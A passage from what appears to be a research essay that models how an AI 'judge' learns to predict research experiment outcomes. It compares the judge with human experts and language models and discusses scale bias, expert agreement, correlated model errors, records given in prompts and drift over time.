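With the larger bias, the judge improves on the expert at first, performs best after about 230 outcomes, and becomes worse than the expert after 1,150. Testing the judge on more small runs wouldn't reveal the decline, because its predictions of small runs keep improving.

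A bias of 0.4 is not extreme. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.80 between the predictable parts of the gains at small and target scale, close to the 0.81 estimated for the small runs of Magnusson and colleagues, although some of their shortfall came from noise. A judge given the size of the bias would keep relying partly on the expert and approach 0.53 instead of 0.30, but estimating the bias requires some runs at the target scale.

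### How much experts really know

The worked example assumes that the expert explains 40% of the variance and so picks the better of two random ideas 72% of the time. There is little direct evidence on expert accuracy. The experts whom Wen and colleagues tested did no better than chance on 45 difficult pairs. Even the top of the 95% interval for their accuracy, about 63%, would mean explaining only 17% of the variance. Experts would probably do better on pairs not chosen for difficulty.

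Agreement between researchers gives a second, indirect estimate of how much of the variance in proposal quality an expert's scores explain. For the TASTE benchmark, Baig and colleagues had ten AI safety researchers score 135 proposals. At first, researchers agreed on the better of two proposals 53% of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers if scores are normally distributed. If their scores have nothing in common except the proposals' real quality, each researcher's scores explain about 9% of the variance in quality. Shared misconceptions would make the true figure lower, so 9% is an upper limit. With 370 comparisons, however, the true rate of agreement could be as high as 58%, which would raise that limit to 25%.

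After researchers discussed the proposals in pairs, their judgments agreed with those of researchers outside the discussion 49% of the time, so discussion didn't help in general. Among judgments made with strong confidence, agreement was 68%, which is high enough that an expert's judgment could explain up to half of the variance. A laboratory could therefore run fewer experiments by asking researchers how sure they are and testing only the ideas they are unsure about.

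These figures may not carry over to predicting results. Nobody carried out the proposals, and the scores cover importance as well as the likely outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote all the proposals and filtered out the weaker ones, so they were probably close in quality. Baig and colleagues recorded why researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different empirical expectations, for example about whether a technique would generalise, and in 21% they valued importance, tractability and novelty differently. Experiments can settle the first kind of disagreement but not the second. In 17% of cases, one of the researchers had misread the proposal.

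The expert a judge has to beat may soon be a language model. The best model that Bansal and colleagues tested explained about half of the variance in their set of small competition tasks before seeing any records. Asking a model the same question many times adds little. In Zou and Liu's tests, the errors of repeated answers had correlations of at least 0.92, even between models from two companies, and the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. At a correlation of 0.95, if one answer is worth 383 outcomes, the average of 20 is worth about 402. A judge that treated the answers as independent would count them as 7,667 outcomes and hardly learn from its own experiments. The models' stated uncertainty was also unreliable, because their intervals contained the true effect between 10% and 100% of the time, depending on the problem.

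### Records that helped faster than the example predicts

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, putting past results in the prompt improved predictions in several set-ups. Squaring the rank correlation gives a rough estimate of the share of variance explained, which can be compared with the worked example.

| Set-up | Records | Rise in squared rank correlation | Rise in the worked example |
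|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for code | 34 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Mathematics distillation | 180 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Pretraining, 100M parameters | 320 | 0.43 | 0.14 |

Lower noise is one likely reason the records helped so much more. In the pretraining set-up, repeating the reference run with new seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.0054 bits per byte, while the model's average error without records was 0.029. The worked example, by contrast, assumes noise larger than the differences between ideas. The changes within one set-up may also vary in far fewer than 50 ways, and some closely resemble recorded ones.

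Each of the three rows comes from a different set-up, with its own metric, noise, range of changes and starting accuracy, so together they don't form a learning curve. A fourth set-up, a diffusion language model, reached a lower correlation with 536 records than pretraining did with 320. Measuring a learning curve would require giving the model different numbers of records from one set-up and testing it on the same changes each time.

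Foster and colleagues come closest to this. Their judge's choices steadily improved as it was shown more earlier solutions and their scores from the same search. When the judge cited at least five earlier scores, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 65% when it cited none. That gap may overstate the benefit of seeing earlier scores, because some easier comparisons also have more relevant results to cite.

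### Does learned judgment go stale?

One argument against relying on recorded outcomes is that research taste loses value as the field changes. Researchers derive their rules of thumb from past experiments, and new methods change the conditions those rules depended on. A model that had read every textbook and old result would then have only a temporary advantage.

The Bayesian model can include this by letting the true effects drift. Suppose they drift enough to reduce a judge's explained share from 0.55 to 0.45 in a year without new data. After 18 months, the judge would be no better than an expert who had kept up with the field and whose share was 0.40. Holding the judge's share at 0.55 would take about 307 new outcomes a year, nearly as many as it took to reach that level.

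Drift also limits how useful old records are. If the effects have drifted by a variance of $q$ per feature since the experiments, any number of old records is at most as informative as $v/q$ new ones. At the same rate of drift, the limit is 1,150 new records if the old ones are one year old and 383 if they are three years old.

The main reply is that experience carries over between set-ups, as it did when Claude Opus 5 predicted results in one pretraining set-up from the records of four others. The nanochat set-up is the most useful test because its baseline had already adopted Muon, just as a field adopts its past discoveries. With records from the other set-ups, the nearest-neighbour method's predictions for nanochat correlated at −0.17 with the results, which is worse than random, but the same records improved Opus 5's predictions. Old results can still help a judge that takes the new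 baseline into account.

Transfer between set-ups doesn't show that the improvement lasts over time, because all five set-ups come from the same period. In one of them, Marin, the improvement was within the margin of error and the records didn't help Opus 5 choose better experiments. The judge trained by Wen and colleagues did well on ideas newer than its base model's training data, but a single test period doesn't show how fast accuracy declines. A laboratory could measure the decline by keeping an old copy of its judge and scoring it every few months on new experiments, including some that neither the judge nor its successors had chosen.
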